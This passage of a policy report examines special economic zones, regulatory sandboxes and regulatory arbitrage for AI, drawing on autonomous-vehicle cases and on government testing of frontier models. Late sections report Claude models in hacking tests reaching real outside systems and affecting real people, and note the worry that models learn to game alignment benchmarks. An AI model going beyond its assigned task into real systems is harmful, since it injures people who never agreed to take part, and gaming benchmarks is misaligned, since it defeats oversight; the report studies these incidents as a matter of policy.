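| AI pilot districts, China | In place since 2019 | Firms and public bodies in chosen cities | Subsidies, local trials |

### Faster permits, and what governments could ask in return

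In November 2024 OpenAI proposed "AI economic zones" in the United States, where governments would approve data centres and their power supply more quickly. Britain announced its AI growth zones in January 2025, starting with Culham in Oxfordshire, and later added sites in north-east England and Wales. Developers there get quicker planning decisions and help connecting to the electricity grid. Neither scheme changes what a company may train or release.

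In rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggests that the US federal government choose regions where companies could quickly build computing clusters that draw at least 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The government would have suppliers fill the companies' orders for turbines and transformers first, lend money for new types of power plant, and shorten environmental reviews. In exchange, the companies would have to protect their models against hackers working for foreign governments.

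Fist argues that developers spend too little on security because they are racing one another. Suppose strong security takes six months to install. If only one developer installs it, that developer falls six months behind its rivals. But if the zone gets its data centre running a year earlier, the developer ends up six months ahead. The government would also help secure the company by attacking its defences to find weaknesses, screening staff and guarding equipment shipments.

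This bargain works only while ordinary permitting stays slow, because a developer that can get a fast permit anyway has little reason to accept an expensive condition. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and open federal land to them, without asking for Fist's security measures in return.

If the government adopted the plan, it would add to frontier developers' safety duties instead of reducing them. The added duty is narrow, since good security stops thieves from taking a dangerous model but does not stop the developer from releasing it. Fist does not propose testing before release.

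The data centre's neighbours would lose protection. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Fist would use emergency and national-security exceptions to avoid the usual process, and secrecy provisions to shield projects from lawsuits. Pollution limits in other laws would still apply, but local people would have less information and fewer chances to object. Fist also expects gas turbines to supply much of the early power.

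The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, wants an EU regulation requiring most member states to create such zones. CFG's *AI data centres in Europe* proposes that authorities decide on permits within 180 days, compared with more than two years in most countries now. If they missed the deadline, the developer would get the permit automatically. The American SANDBOX Act would similarly treat an agency's silence as approval, but automatic approval is less dangerous for a data centre, because officials would already have chosen the site and published the criteria.

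CFG's security standards are weaker than Fist's where they matter most for frontier AI. CFG proposes three tiers and places the training of large models in the middle one, which should withstand criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Only the top tier, which CFG reserves for critical work such as defence and elections, should withstand state-backed hackers. A company could therefore follow the rules for training a frontier model and still lose it to a foreign intelligence service. Since a stolen model can do the same damage wherever the thief takes it, the EU would do better to put the most capable models in the top tier.

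AI Now Institute's *Oppose State “Special Economic Zones”* objects to zones that American states and AI companies are promoting for data centres. The institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that companies get large tax breaks, residents rarely see the benefits, and nobody has to answer to the community.

The argument about benefits is strongest where a zone cuts taxes, and even a supporter's figures partly support it. Mark Lutter, who runs the Charter Cities Institute, estimates that a data centre costs $200 million to $400 million and employs 30 to 50 full-time technical workers, or one technical job for every $7 million or $8 million. He also expects hundreds of jobs in local services. The argument about accountability applies to permit zones as well. Fist recommends federal land partly because local governments have limited control over it, which is what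 AI Now fears.

### Freedom Cities

In 2023 Donald Trump proposed building up to ten "Freedom Cities" on federal land. They were still a proposal in 2026, when the Foundation for American Innovation discussed them. In *Freedom Cities*, Lutter explains how they could work legally.

Congress would first pass an act allowing the heads of certain agencies to waive or speed up their own rules inside the cities. Lutter names the Department of Health and Human Services (which includes the FDA), the Department of Transportation and the Federal Aviation Administration. A task force led by the White House would choose the sites, set performance benchmarks and give final approval. Private landowners could also opt in, and towns could vote to join. Any business could then move there, as in an ordinary economic zone.

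The three agencies could relax rules on products that use AI. Lutter would cut one to two years from early human trials of "AI-based therapies" once preclinical tests had shown them to be safe. He would also reduce the wait for permission to fly drones beyond the operator's sight from 12 months to under three. But none of the agencies supervises the training or release of AI models, and Lutter does not name any AI safety rule to waive.

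Early trials exist largely to find harms that laboratory and animal tests miss. Cutting a three-year trial to one year would miss a side effect that usually appears after 18 months. Lutter also wants seriously ill patients to get experimental treatments more easily, partly to collect data sooner. That may be worthwhile for the patients, but without a comparison group, the data would be as hard to interpret as Minicircle's.

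Lutter promises "rigorous safety and environmental standards" but does not specify them, though he gives numbers and deadlines for the exemptions. The paper lists "regulatory arbitrage" as one attraction of sites in Utah and Texas. Lutter uses the phrase to mean simpler permits that draw in business, without the usual implication that other people bear the risk. Whether people outside the city would bear any risk depends on the product, since a drone can crash beyond the city limits while a badly designed apartment block mainly endangers its residents.

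The task force would track results to guide later reforms, which is more than most zones do. But the benefits Lutter estimates are investment and jobs. More than half of the projected investment is in housing, and the total of about 770,000 jobs includes some double counting. Lutter treats 455,000 construction and energy jobs as direct, although that figure already includes indirect jobs, and then adds another half for indirect jobs.

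The Freedom Cities Coalition, an interest group whose members include Próspera's chief of staff, has described three legal ways to create freedom cities. According to Weiß, these are an executive order, which would come with restrictions; special regulatory and tax zones approved by Congress; and "federal enclaves", which would have the strongest legal powers. Weiß criticises the coalition for ignoring how regulation protects people, and expects owners or chief executives, rather than voters, to hold power in the cities.

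A federal enclave could affect frontier AI more than anything in Lutter's paper, because much state law does not apply on land under exclusive federal control. A developer in an enclave inside California might argue that it no longer had to follow the state's 2025 frontier AI law, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans. The argument might fail, since the company would still do business with people in the rest of the state. Congress could avoid the dispute by stating in the act that state AI safety laws continue to apply.

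### The Gulf: an investor's idea and two government schemes

In 2024 Semafor reported that an investor had suggested a Gulf zone without copyright, where developers could train models on books and music without fearing lawsuits. Courtney Powell of the venture capital firm 500 Global recounted the idea without endorsing it, and there was no sign that Emirati leaders would consider it. Such a zone would be a clear case of regulatory arbitrage, because most of the authors and musicians who lost income would live elsewhere.

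The Emirates' actual programme is more cautious. The federal government and the Dubai Future Foundation, a state body, launched the Regulations Lab in 2019. Under a 2018 law, the cabinet can give a company a temporary licence to test AI or another new technology that existing laws do not cover, and officials can use what they learn to write permanent rules. The lab is therefore a national sandbox, not a zone. A driverless taxi company could use it if the traffic law assumed that every car had a driver. A company that only wants to train a model does not need a temporary licence unless an existing law impedes it.

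Semafor also mentions Emirati zones for testing driverless cars, health technology and cryptocurrency, and notes that the leadership's centralised power makes rules easy to adjust. The government could therefore tighten a safety rule quickly after an accident, or relax one just as quickly to attract a company.

Oman's sultan created an Artificial Intelligence Special Zone in the capital, Muscat, on 30 April 2026. The Sultanate of Oman's *Royal Decree 50/2026* (2026) has only four articles and gives projects in the zone the incentives already available under the country's general law on zones, although the Oman Observer (2026) wrote that the zone would offer "a tailored regulatory framework".

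That law, the Sultanate of Oman's *Royal Decree 38/2025* (2025), keeps all other Omani laws in force inside a zone unless it or the decree creating the zone makes an exception. The exceptions are mostly commercial. Most companies pay no income tax for ten years, and the finance minister can renew the exemption twice for special activities. They pay no customs duty on equipment, and foreigners can own them outright. Officials must decide on work permits within five working days, or the applicant gets the permit automatically.

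One article of Oman's zones law lets ministers grant a company's "strategic project" "additional advantages, incentives, and facilities" that do not appear in any law. These more likely mean benefits such as land or services than permission for an AI developer to ignore a safety rule, because the article omits the word "exemptions", which the law uses elsewhere beside those three words. Times of Oman's *Executive Regulations issued for Special Economic Zones and Free Zones Law* (2026) reported in September that Oman had issued detailed regulations for its zones. Regulations rank below the law, so they should not be able to remove a safety rule that the law keeps in force.

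Oman's AI Special Zone will be next to the Civil Aviation Authority's headquarters, near Muscat's airport, according to *Strategic airport location for Oman’s AI Special Zone* (Prabhu, 2026). Afouq, the private company that will develop and run the zone, hopes to attract semiconductor, quantum computing and cybersecurity businesses.

MEA Tech Watch's *Oman's first AI special economic zone targets $275 million in investment* described Afouq's talks with technology companies as exploratory. Lutter estimates that $275 million would pay for about one data centre. Oman has set up the legal framework for an AI business park but has not yet begun experimenting with AI regulation.

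### China's local AI experiments

China's Ministry of Science and Technology has created AI pilot districts in major cities, 12 by Wu's count, under a 2017 national plan. The ministry's guidelines favoured cities that already had strong universities, AI companies and infrastructure. This is a sensible way to find places that can run a trial, but it repeats the bias towards richer places that Wang and Yang found in China's policy experiments generally.

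China's central government judges local officials by whether they meet its targets, with little regard to how. This leaves cities free to try their own methods, though national leaders can still stop a trial or spread it, as they did with Shenzhen's land sales. American federal officials have no such power over the states. Wu traces China's national law on personal data to local trials of this kind, and finds that technology rules have followed the same pattern since 2019.

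In July 2024, for example, Shenzhen's intermediate court began using a language model in contract disputes and complex commercial cases. A local company, DiBo, developed the software, which extracts information from past cases, builds profiles of the parties and recommends an order to the judge. Wu calls the programme "fully automated", but that is too strong if a judge still has to decide whether to accept the recommendation.

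The Supreme People's Court had already told lower courts in December 2022 to adopt AI, with the aim of full integration by 2030. Shenzhen's trial therefore could not settle whether Chinese courts should use AI at all, but it could show whether one design worked well. To find out, officials would need to know how often judges rejected the software's advice, and how often higher courts overturned rulings made with it, compared with similar cases decided without it.

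A local trial can also give a company influence over the officials who are supposed to judge it. Wu points out that courts come to depend on private developers for updates and security, while the developers gain access to government data. Wu sees a similar closeness in Hangzhou, where the online retailer Alibaba is based. A study by the legal scholar Angela Zhang found that the city's internet court held Alibaba's shopping site Taobao liable in only 1 per cent of the e-commerce cases it handled from 2019 to 2021. Wu regards this as a sign of bias towards a local company, though it could also be explained by most of the claims being weak.

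Cities also differ in how they treat AI companies. Shenzhen's government wants products on the market quickly and subsidizes AI in phones, computers and home appliances. Beijing's city government emphasizes public services and social stability more. Wu warns that Shenzhen's approach could lead to looser oversight. Lax enforcement could be dangerous, but it is not a legal exemption. China's national rules on generative AI, which require a security assessment for some services open to the public, still apply in Shenzhen.

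Local decisions do not always lead to a national rule. In 2020 a Shenzhen court ruled that Tencent, a Shenzhen company, held the copyright in an article its AI had written. In 2023 a Beijing court gave the copyright in an AI-generated image to the person who had used the model, not to the model's developer. Wu considers the reasoning in the two cases incompatible and blames local protectionism for some of the uncertainty. The conflict may be smaller than Wu suggests, because Tencent had both developed and used its software. But the Supreme People's Court had not clarified the matter when Wu wrote, so a developer could not be sure which court's reasoning would apply to its model.

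## Do AI developers move to where the rules are looser?

The clearest case of an AI company moving to escape a rule is Uber taking its self-driving cars from California to Arizona. In December 2016, Uber began testing self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without the permit that California requires for autonomous vehicles, which the state defined as vehicles that can drive "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person". According to Lincoln Daily News' *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*, Uber argued that its cars did not meet this definition because a person had to monitor them constantly.

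California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars. It also offered to help Uber get a permit "as expeditiously as possible", according to The Register's *Uber's self-driving cars get kicked out of SF, seek refuge in Arizona* (2016). Uber loaded the cars onto trucks the next day.

Arizona required only the registration that any car needs. *Uber moves its self-driving cars to Arizona after California revokes registration* (Etehad, 2016) quotes the state's governor, Doug Ducey, welcoming Uber "with open arms and wide open roads". Twenty other companies, including Google and Tesla, were following California's rules at the time, so the permit requirement was not effectively a ban on testing. Uber also had earlier reasons to choose Arizona. According to Fortune (2016), it had announced a research partnership with the University of Arizona in 2015,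 the year Ducey signed an order allowing self-driving tests. The dispute with California probably determined when these cars went to Arizona, but Uber might well have expanded there anyway.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, near Phoenix. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which describes safeguards that failed one after another.

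The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her at 39 miles per hour. Its software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, when braking could no longer prevent it. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard just to soften a collision, and relied on the person in the driver's seat to take over. That person, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down for about five seconds.

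Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, partly because it feared its radar and Volvo's would interfere with each other. It had cut the crew from two people to one. A camera filmed the operator, but Uber rarely checked the footage. Vasquez, the operator, had completed the same route 73 times, and the NTSB considered her inattention a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a machine that nearly always works.

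The NTSB concluded that Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on the passenger seat while she looked at work messages on a second phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023).

The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors: Uber's poor safety procedures, Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's "insufficient oversight". Arizona had never asked Uber for an application or a safety plan. Its 2015 order required only that someone, inside the car or elsewhere, direct the car's movement if necessary.

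### Would a California permit have prevented it?

California's permit rules might not have saved Herzberg. They required trained operators who actively monitored the car, prior testing in controlled conditions, crash reports and an annual count of disengagements, which are times when the software or the operator ends automated driving. The NTSB's list of the conditions does not include a second operator or a check that the operator is paying attention. The NTSB also warned that no comprehensive study had tested whether state rules work, and it cited a criticism that counting disengagements can reward a company for leaving its software in control when the operator should take over.

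Uber was also testing in Pittsburgh before the crash, when Pennsylvania had no guidance for such tests. The evidence therefore supports a narrower criticism of Arizona than the story of a company fleeing to a lawless state suggests. The criticism is that Arizona gave up the chance to ask Uber what would happen if a test car's only operator looked away.

Pennsylvania's regulators learned from the fatal crash, although it happened in another state. Officials told the NTSB that it had significantly influenced the guidance they published in July 2018. Under that guidance, a company that wants to test above 25 miles per hour must either put a second operator in the front seat or give a single operator enhanced training. The state's permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing there applied for it, and officials asked each company for more information before approving its application.

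Arizona changed its rules less. Ducey suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, but the NTSB found in November 2019 that any other company could still test as Uber had. A 2021 law turned much of an earlier executive order into statute, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. Under Arizona's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles*, a company that wants to run cars with nobody at the wheel must file a plan for dealing with the police. It must also state in writing that the cars can obey traffic law and will reach a safe condition if the software fails, but the statute does not require anyone to check this.

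Companies that test with a safety driver now fill in an application too, affirming that they comply with the law. ADOT promises to contact them within 48 hours. The NTSB had recommended a more demanding process, in which companies would submit a plan for managing the risk of crashes and inattentive operators, and a group of experts would evaluate it before the state allowed any test.

Uber resumed testing in Pennsylvania in December 2018 with two people in each car and a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away. It simulated the Tempe crash with newer software and found that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. Vasquez, the safety driver in the crash, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, NHPR reported.

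### Cruise and the missing footage

California had a serious case five years later. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then started to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met state officials the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video officials saw ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise maintained it had shared the material promptly.

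The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service on 24 October, mainly because it judged the cars unsafe for the public and said the company had misrepresented safety information. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says that Cruise could keep testing with a safety driver. The order had no force in other states, but Cruise halted its robotaxis nationwide. A company that loses a regulator's trust may also lose the trust of customers and investors elsewhere, which reduces what it can gain by moving.

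California's permits did not prevent the injury, and its officials nearly missed the most important part of it, but they had clear grounds to stop the service once they found out. Arizona's driverless-car law expressly lets its transport department stop a company that fails to file its paperwork, though the state had already found a way to stop Uber.

California tightened its rules in April 2026. Under the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test a car for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to offer a commercial service. It must also submit a structured argument that the car is safe and report the miles driven. The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, speed, area or operation in bad weather, whereas before it could only suspend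 the permit or do nothing.

### Waymo's record under the same rules

Arizona's defenders have their own strong example in Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, two years before it did so in San Francisco. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024.

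Companies had to report even trivial bumps to the federal government, while people often don't report real crashes to anyone. The researchers therefore read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They concluded that this was true of only 22 per cent of 736 incidents. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an 81 per cent reduction in injury crashes.

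More than half of the driverless miles that Waymo drove in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024 were in Phoenix. California has since overtaken Phoenix, with about 55 per cent of the 271.3 million driverless miles Waymo reports up to June 2026, compared with about 34 per cent in Phoenix. Arizona's openness may have helped Waymo gather experience early, though Phoenix could also have been an easier place to start.

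The result is hard to attribute to either state's rules. IIHS found a larger reduction in crashes in Phoenix (76 per cent) than in San Francisco (35 per cent). Waymo's figures for injury crashes, which cover a longer period, show a larger reduction in San Francisco (90 per cent) than in Phoenix (71 per cent). Most of that difference comes from the human drivers, who injure people far more often per mile in San Francisco. Waymo's own rate was similar in both cities, at 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix, so the company seems to drive to much the same standard wherever it operates.

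Waymo's cars still make mistakes that may not show up in average crash rates. The NTSB is investigating reports that the company's cars in Austin, Texas, repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children.

Uber and Waymo both tested under Arizona's light rules, but they differed in how carefully they worked. The state had no procedure for identifying careless companies in advance. The Goldwater Institute, an Arizona think tank that favours limited government, sees the law's minimal data reporting and the transport department's narrow powers as advantages because they give companies certainty. But only Waymo published its mileage in enough detail for IIHS to calculate a crash rate, so nobody could tell from the public figures if another company's cars were crashing five times as often per mile.

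### Withheld releases and threats to leave

Uber's cars could only hurt people on the roads where they drove, so Arizona's looser rules mainly put its own residents at risk. A frontier AI developer can more easily split its activities across jurisdictions. It can register in one, train a model in a second, use the model internally in a third and sell it in a hundred more. Different laws apply to each activity, so the evidence of regulatory arbitrage also differs.

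Rules most visibly affect where developers sell. Google left the EU out when it opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries in May 2023. Bard launched there in July, after talks with Ireland's data protection regulator, with clearer information and more controls for users. In June 2024 Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features from the EU, citing a competition law, and brought them to European iPhones the following spring. The month after Apple's decision, Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, because European regulation was unpredictable. The licence for its Llama 3.2 models barred EU residents and EU-based companies from using the multimodal versions, though Europeans could still use products others had built with them.

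This is good evidence that law affects when and where companies release AI, but poor evidence about the effect of safety rules, because the disputes concerned data protection and competition, and the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models did not begin to apply until August 2025. Withholding a product is also not arbitrage in the usual sense. Europeans lost the features but avoided whatever risk came with using them. Withholding a frontier model that can help write malicious software protects them less, because a criminal outside the EU can still use it to attack a European hospital.

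Threats to leave are more common than departures. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the company might cease operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed moving out of California in case the state blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied planning to move. The next month California's attorney general allowed the restructuring after negotiating several concessions, and listed a commitment to stay in the state among them. Outsiders cannot tell how much the possibility of a move influenced the talks, but a company may gain from such a threat without moving.

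Relocating is a poor way to avoid the AI Act's rules, because Article 2 ties the Act's duties on general-purpose models to sales in the EU. Under the Act's preamble, a developer that sells in the EU should also have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, wherever it trained the model. A developer that trained in the copyright-free Gulf zone one investor imagined would therefore still have that duty unless it gave up its European customers.

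California's 2025 frontier AI law also applies largely regardless of where a company is based. It defines a frontier developer by the computing power used to train its models, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The definitions don't mention the location of the company's headquarters or of the training. A court would probably still require some connection with California before letting the state enforce the law, but selling to millions of Californians would be a strong one. A developer that moved to Texas and kept those customers would probably remain subject to the law.

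### Chips in other countries

Chinese laboratories provide the strongest evidence that rules can change where training happens. American export controls restrict sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, but for years Chinese companies could rent the same chips in foreign data centres, so the laboratories stayed in China and moved only their computing abroad.

The United States has now restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot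 expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it can no longer rent chips abroad at all. If that is right, Moonshot had benefited greatly from renting abroad.

The rule these companies worked around is meant to limit a rival country's computing power, and it does not require developers to test their models or make them safer. The case is still relevant to safety rules. The United States could act against data centres in other countries because the rule applies to the chips wherever they are, and because the US government has influence over who gets them. A government without that influence could not copy this approach.

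There is much less evidence that developers choose where to train in order to avoid safety duties. The European and Californian laws apply regardless of where a model was trained, so moving the training would achieve little. Electricity, building permits and access to chips matter more. Moving is also slow and expensive. Uber could put 16 cars on trucks in a day, but a large data centre takes years to build, and its owner can't move it in response to a new law.

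### Registration and internal use

There is only weak evidence that frontier developers choose where to register or keep their headquarters because of safety rules. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, like most large American companies, and both have stayed in San Francisco since California passed its frontier law. Many of the researchers they want to hire live nearby, and moving would risk losing some of them to a competitor. Their decision to stay proves less because the law is fairly light. Developers mainly have to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents, so a company would save little by leaving. A law that could block a release might give them more reason to leave.

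Internal use is the hardest of the four choices to assess. A developer may use a new model for months to write code or conduct research before selling it, or may never sell it. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a company could avoid most of the Act's duties without relocating by using a model only internally. California goes further and requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

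There is no well-documented case of a developer moving internal use of its models to another jurisdiction to avoid a rule. This is only weak reassurance, because few rules on internal use exist and developers rarely disclose where their unreleased models run. A company could shift this work to servers in another country without a visible relocation or a public announcement.

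## Could a frontier model be tested in a sandbox or zone, and under what conditions?

A sandbox is least able to reach unreleased models on a developer's own servers. Bud's test needed a product, some customers and a licensing rule that kept the product from those customers. A frontier model can be dangerous before it has any customers, and soon after release it may have millions. Some parts of the sandbox procedure therefore fail, but others still work.

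### Where the procedure fails

Capping the number of customers protects people only while the product is not on general sale. Developers often release a new model in many countries at once, and limiting one product built on it then achieves very little. In its 2025 guide to sandbox design, *Learning from Practice*, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a data-policy think tank, sees little regulatory benefit in sandboxing products that are already widely available. A regulator can still cap a new use of an existing model if the law has so far kept AI out of that task, even though millions of people already chat with the same model. A zone's boundary can contain robots and other machines that physically stay inside, but it contains software no better than a cap does, because customers can reach software from anywhere.

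Stop conditions and end dates work only if someone can turn the product off. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so that anyone can download and run it. The EU's AI Office can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but it can't delete copies that people have already downloaded. The important tests of such a model therefore have to happen before its weights are published. The developer could first offer the model only through its own servers for a few months, while a regulator could still stop access. Testers should also try the model with its safeguards removed, because people who download it can remove them.

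Sandbox plans also start too late for some dangers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as of 15 July, rates catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, as more likely to come from Anthropic's own use of its models than from customers' use. The company's most capable model at that date had no customers, so a sandbox case officer would have had no reason to see it. Incident reports and outside inspectors can still work for such models. Regulating by location is also more useful for them than for products on sale, because a developer trains and runs its unreleased models in particular data centres. A zone could offer fast building permits on condition that inspectors get access, much as Tim Fist proposed for security. Such a zone would impose extra duties, and a developer could avoid them by building elsewhere.

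A sandbox protects participants through consent, complaints procedures and compensation, but these do little for people outside the trial. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models got into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search had left out some transcripts, and the fourth case turned up later, so the company scanned a broader set of 481 million and found nothing else as serious. A trial of an AI agent therefore needs containment that somebody has checked, and complete logs in case the first search for accidents misses one.

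The worst harms are also rare, so by the rule of three, experts can learn almost nothing about them from a few thousand uses without incident. They learn more by testing whether a model can do something dangerous at all. If a model writes a working attack on a power grid even once, that shows it has the capability, even if 10,000 ordinary conversations were harmless. Finding out what a model would try to do on its own is much harder. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results from alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them.

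Finally, a test result for one version of a model goes out of date quickly. In the ten weeks after 15 July 2026, less than half the length of a typical FCA test, Anthropic released both Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. A regulator can require the company to repeat the tests on every new version, as Upstart's monitor recommended. It can also focus on questions about the rule itself, since a finding that a rule is unclear or unnecessary may stay true for years after the tested model is no longer in use.

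### What is there to waive?

A company will accept a case officer and monthly reports in return for relief only if a rule is actually in its way. Frontier developers have few such rules:

| Duties | Who must comply | Status in December 2026 | Sandbox relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Developers of general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | None |
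| EU: testing for and reducing serious risks, incident reports, security | Developers of the most capable models | Enforceable since August 2026 | None |
| California: safety plan, incident reports, summaries of internal-use risks | Frontier developers, with the heaviest duties on the largest | In force since January 2026 | None |
| New York: safety plan, incident reports | Large frontier developers | Due to take effect in January 2027 | None |

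The EU duties became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Act exempts research before a model reaches the market but not testing in real-world conditions, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out, and calling a product a "beta" does not change this.

No existing sandbox relaxes any of the duties in the table. Europe's sandboxes admit AI systems, as would the planned EU-level one, but the duties apply to models. Utah and Texas can waive only their own rules. The SANDBOX Act would allow waivers of federal regulations, but the main federal scheme for testing frontier models is voluntary, so developers don't need a waiver to opt out.

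Most of these duties exist to produce information, so waiving them would make it harder to learn about safety. A regulator that excused a developer from reporting incidents, for example, would lose the information it opened the sandbox to get. Under California's law, each company also writes its own safety plan, which gives it some control over what it must do. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin accused Anthropic of writing a weaker plan for compliance, with no binding terms on internal use. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility.

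A regulator could usefully experiment with the form of these duties. For example, three volunteers might give officials a live feed of incidents for a year instead of filing separate reports, and officials could see which method was more informative. Developers seem more interested in changing the law for everyone. Mowshowitz also discusses a leaked draft of a federal bill from Anthropic, and doubts it was better than passing nothing because it would have replaced so much state law. A change like that has no test plan, end date or comparison of results.

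The rules that block frontier products mostly concern specific tasks, such as requirements that a licensed person approve a prescription, legal document or financial plan. Relief from such a rule can matter a great deal to the company that built the product, and the model developer's duties can stay in place.

### Government testing without waivers

Governments already test frontier models without relaxing any rules. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under agreements with their developers. NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined the programme. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced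 or removed so that testers can see everything the model can do, which is much more access than the MHRA had to the products in its Airlock.

The public gets much less from this testing. NIST's announcement includes no results for any model, some of the testing can take place in classified settings, and the improvements that follow are voluntary.

An executive order of June 2026 added a test of models' hacking abilities, which the Federation of American Scientists describes in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Officials set a classified threshold, and participating developers give the government access to any model that crosses it for up to 30 days before releasing the model to selected "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency helps set the threshold and makes the final decision on whether a model crosses it. The federation objects that no outside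 expert can catch a mistake. It wants federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, to act as independent assessors.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finalised the framework in August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government that month. The government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed hacking test could help hackers. But developers outside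 the scheme and regulators in other countries can't learn from a standard they have never seen.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published more, including an account of a test that went wrong. It gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, which was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking and deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute disclosed this on 4 August and no longer allows internet access as standard.

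A small test is good at finding behaviour that appears in one run in five, and 43 runs were enough. However, the people it affected had not agreed to take part. A government evaluator with an unrestricted model is also a source of risk, so it needs a containment plan that someone else has approved.

### Singapore tests the application

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox tests products built on AI models. It pairs companies that build or use generative AI applications with specialist testers, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation launched the sandbox in July 2025, after a pilot that began that February. IAPP's *Singapore offers potential blueprint for AI sandbox initiatives* contrasts it with Senator Cruz's proposal. Participants in Singapore get a product test based on 11 principles,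 such as transparency and safety, instead of a waiver.

Singapore's sandbox has tested 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*. Some were agents, and testers looked for weaknesses such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the AI will read. Human experts were essential at every stage of the pilot, from designing tests to interpreting the results, according to EDB, the country's investment promotion agency. Singapore turned what it learned into a voluntary testing guide for all companies, and has since started a scheme to certify testing firms. The AI Verify Foundation also publishes case studies showing how testers approached different applications, including a recruitment tool and a medical one.

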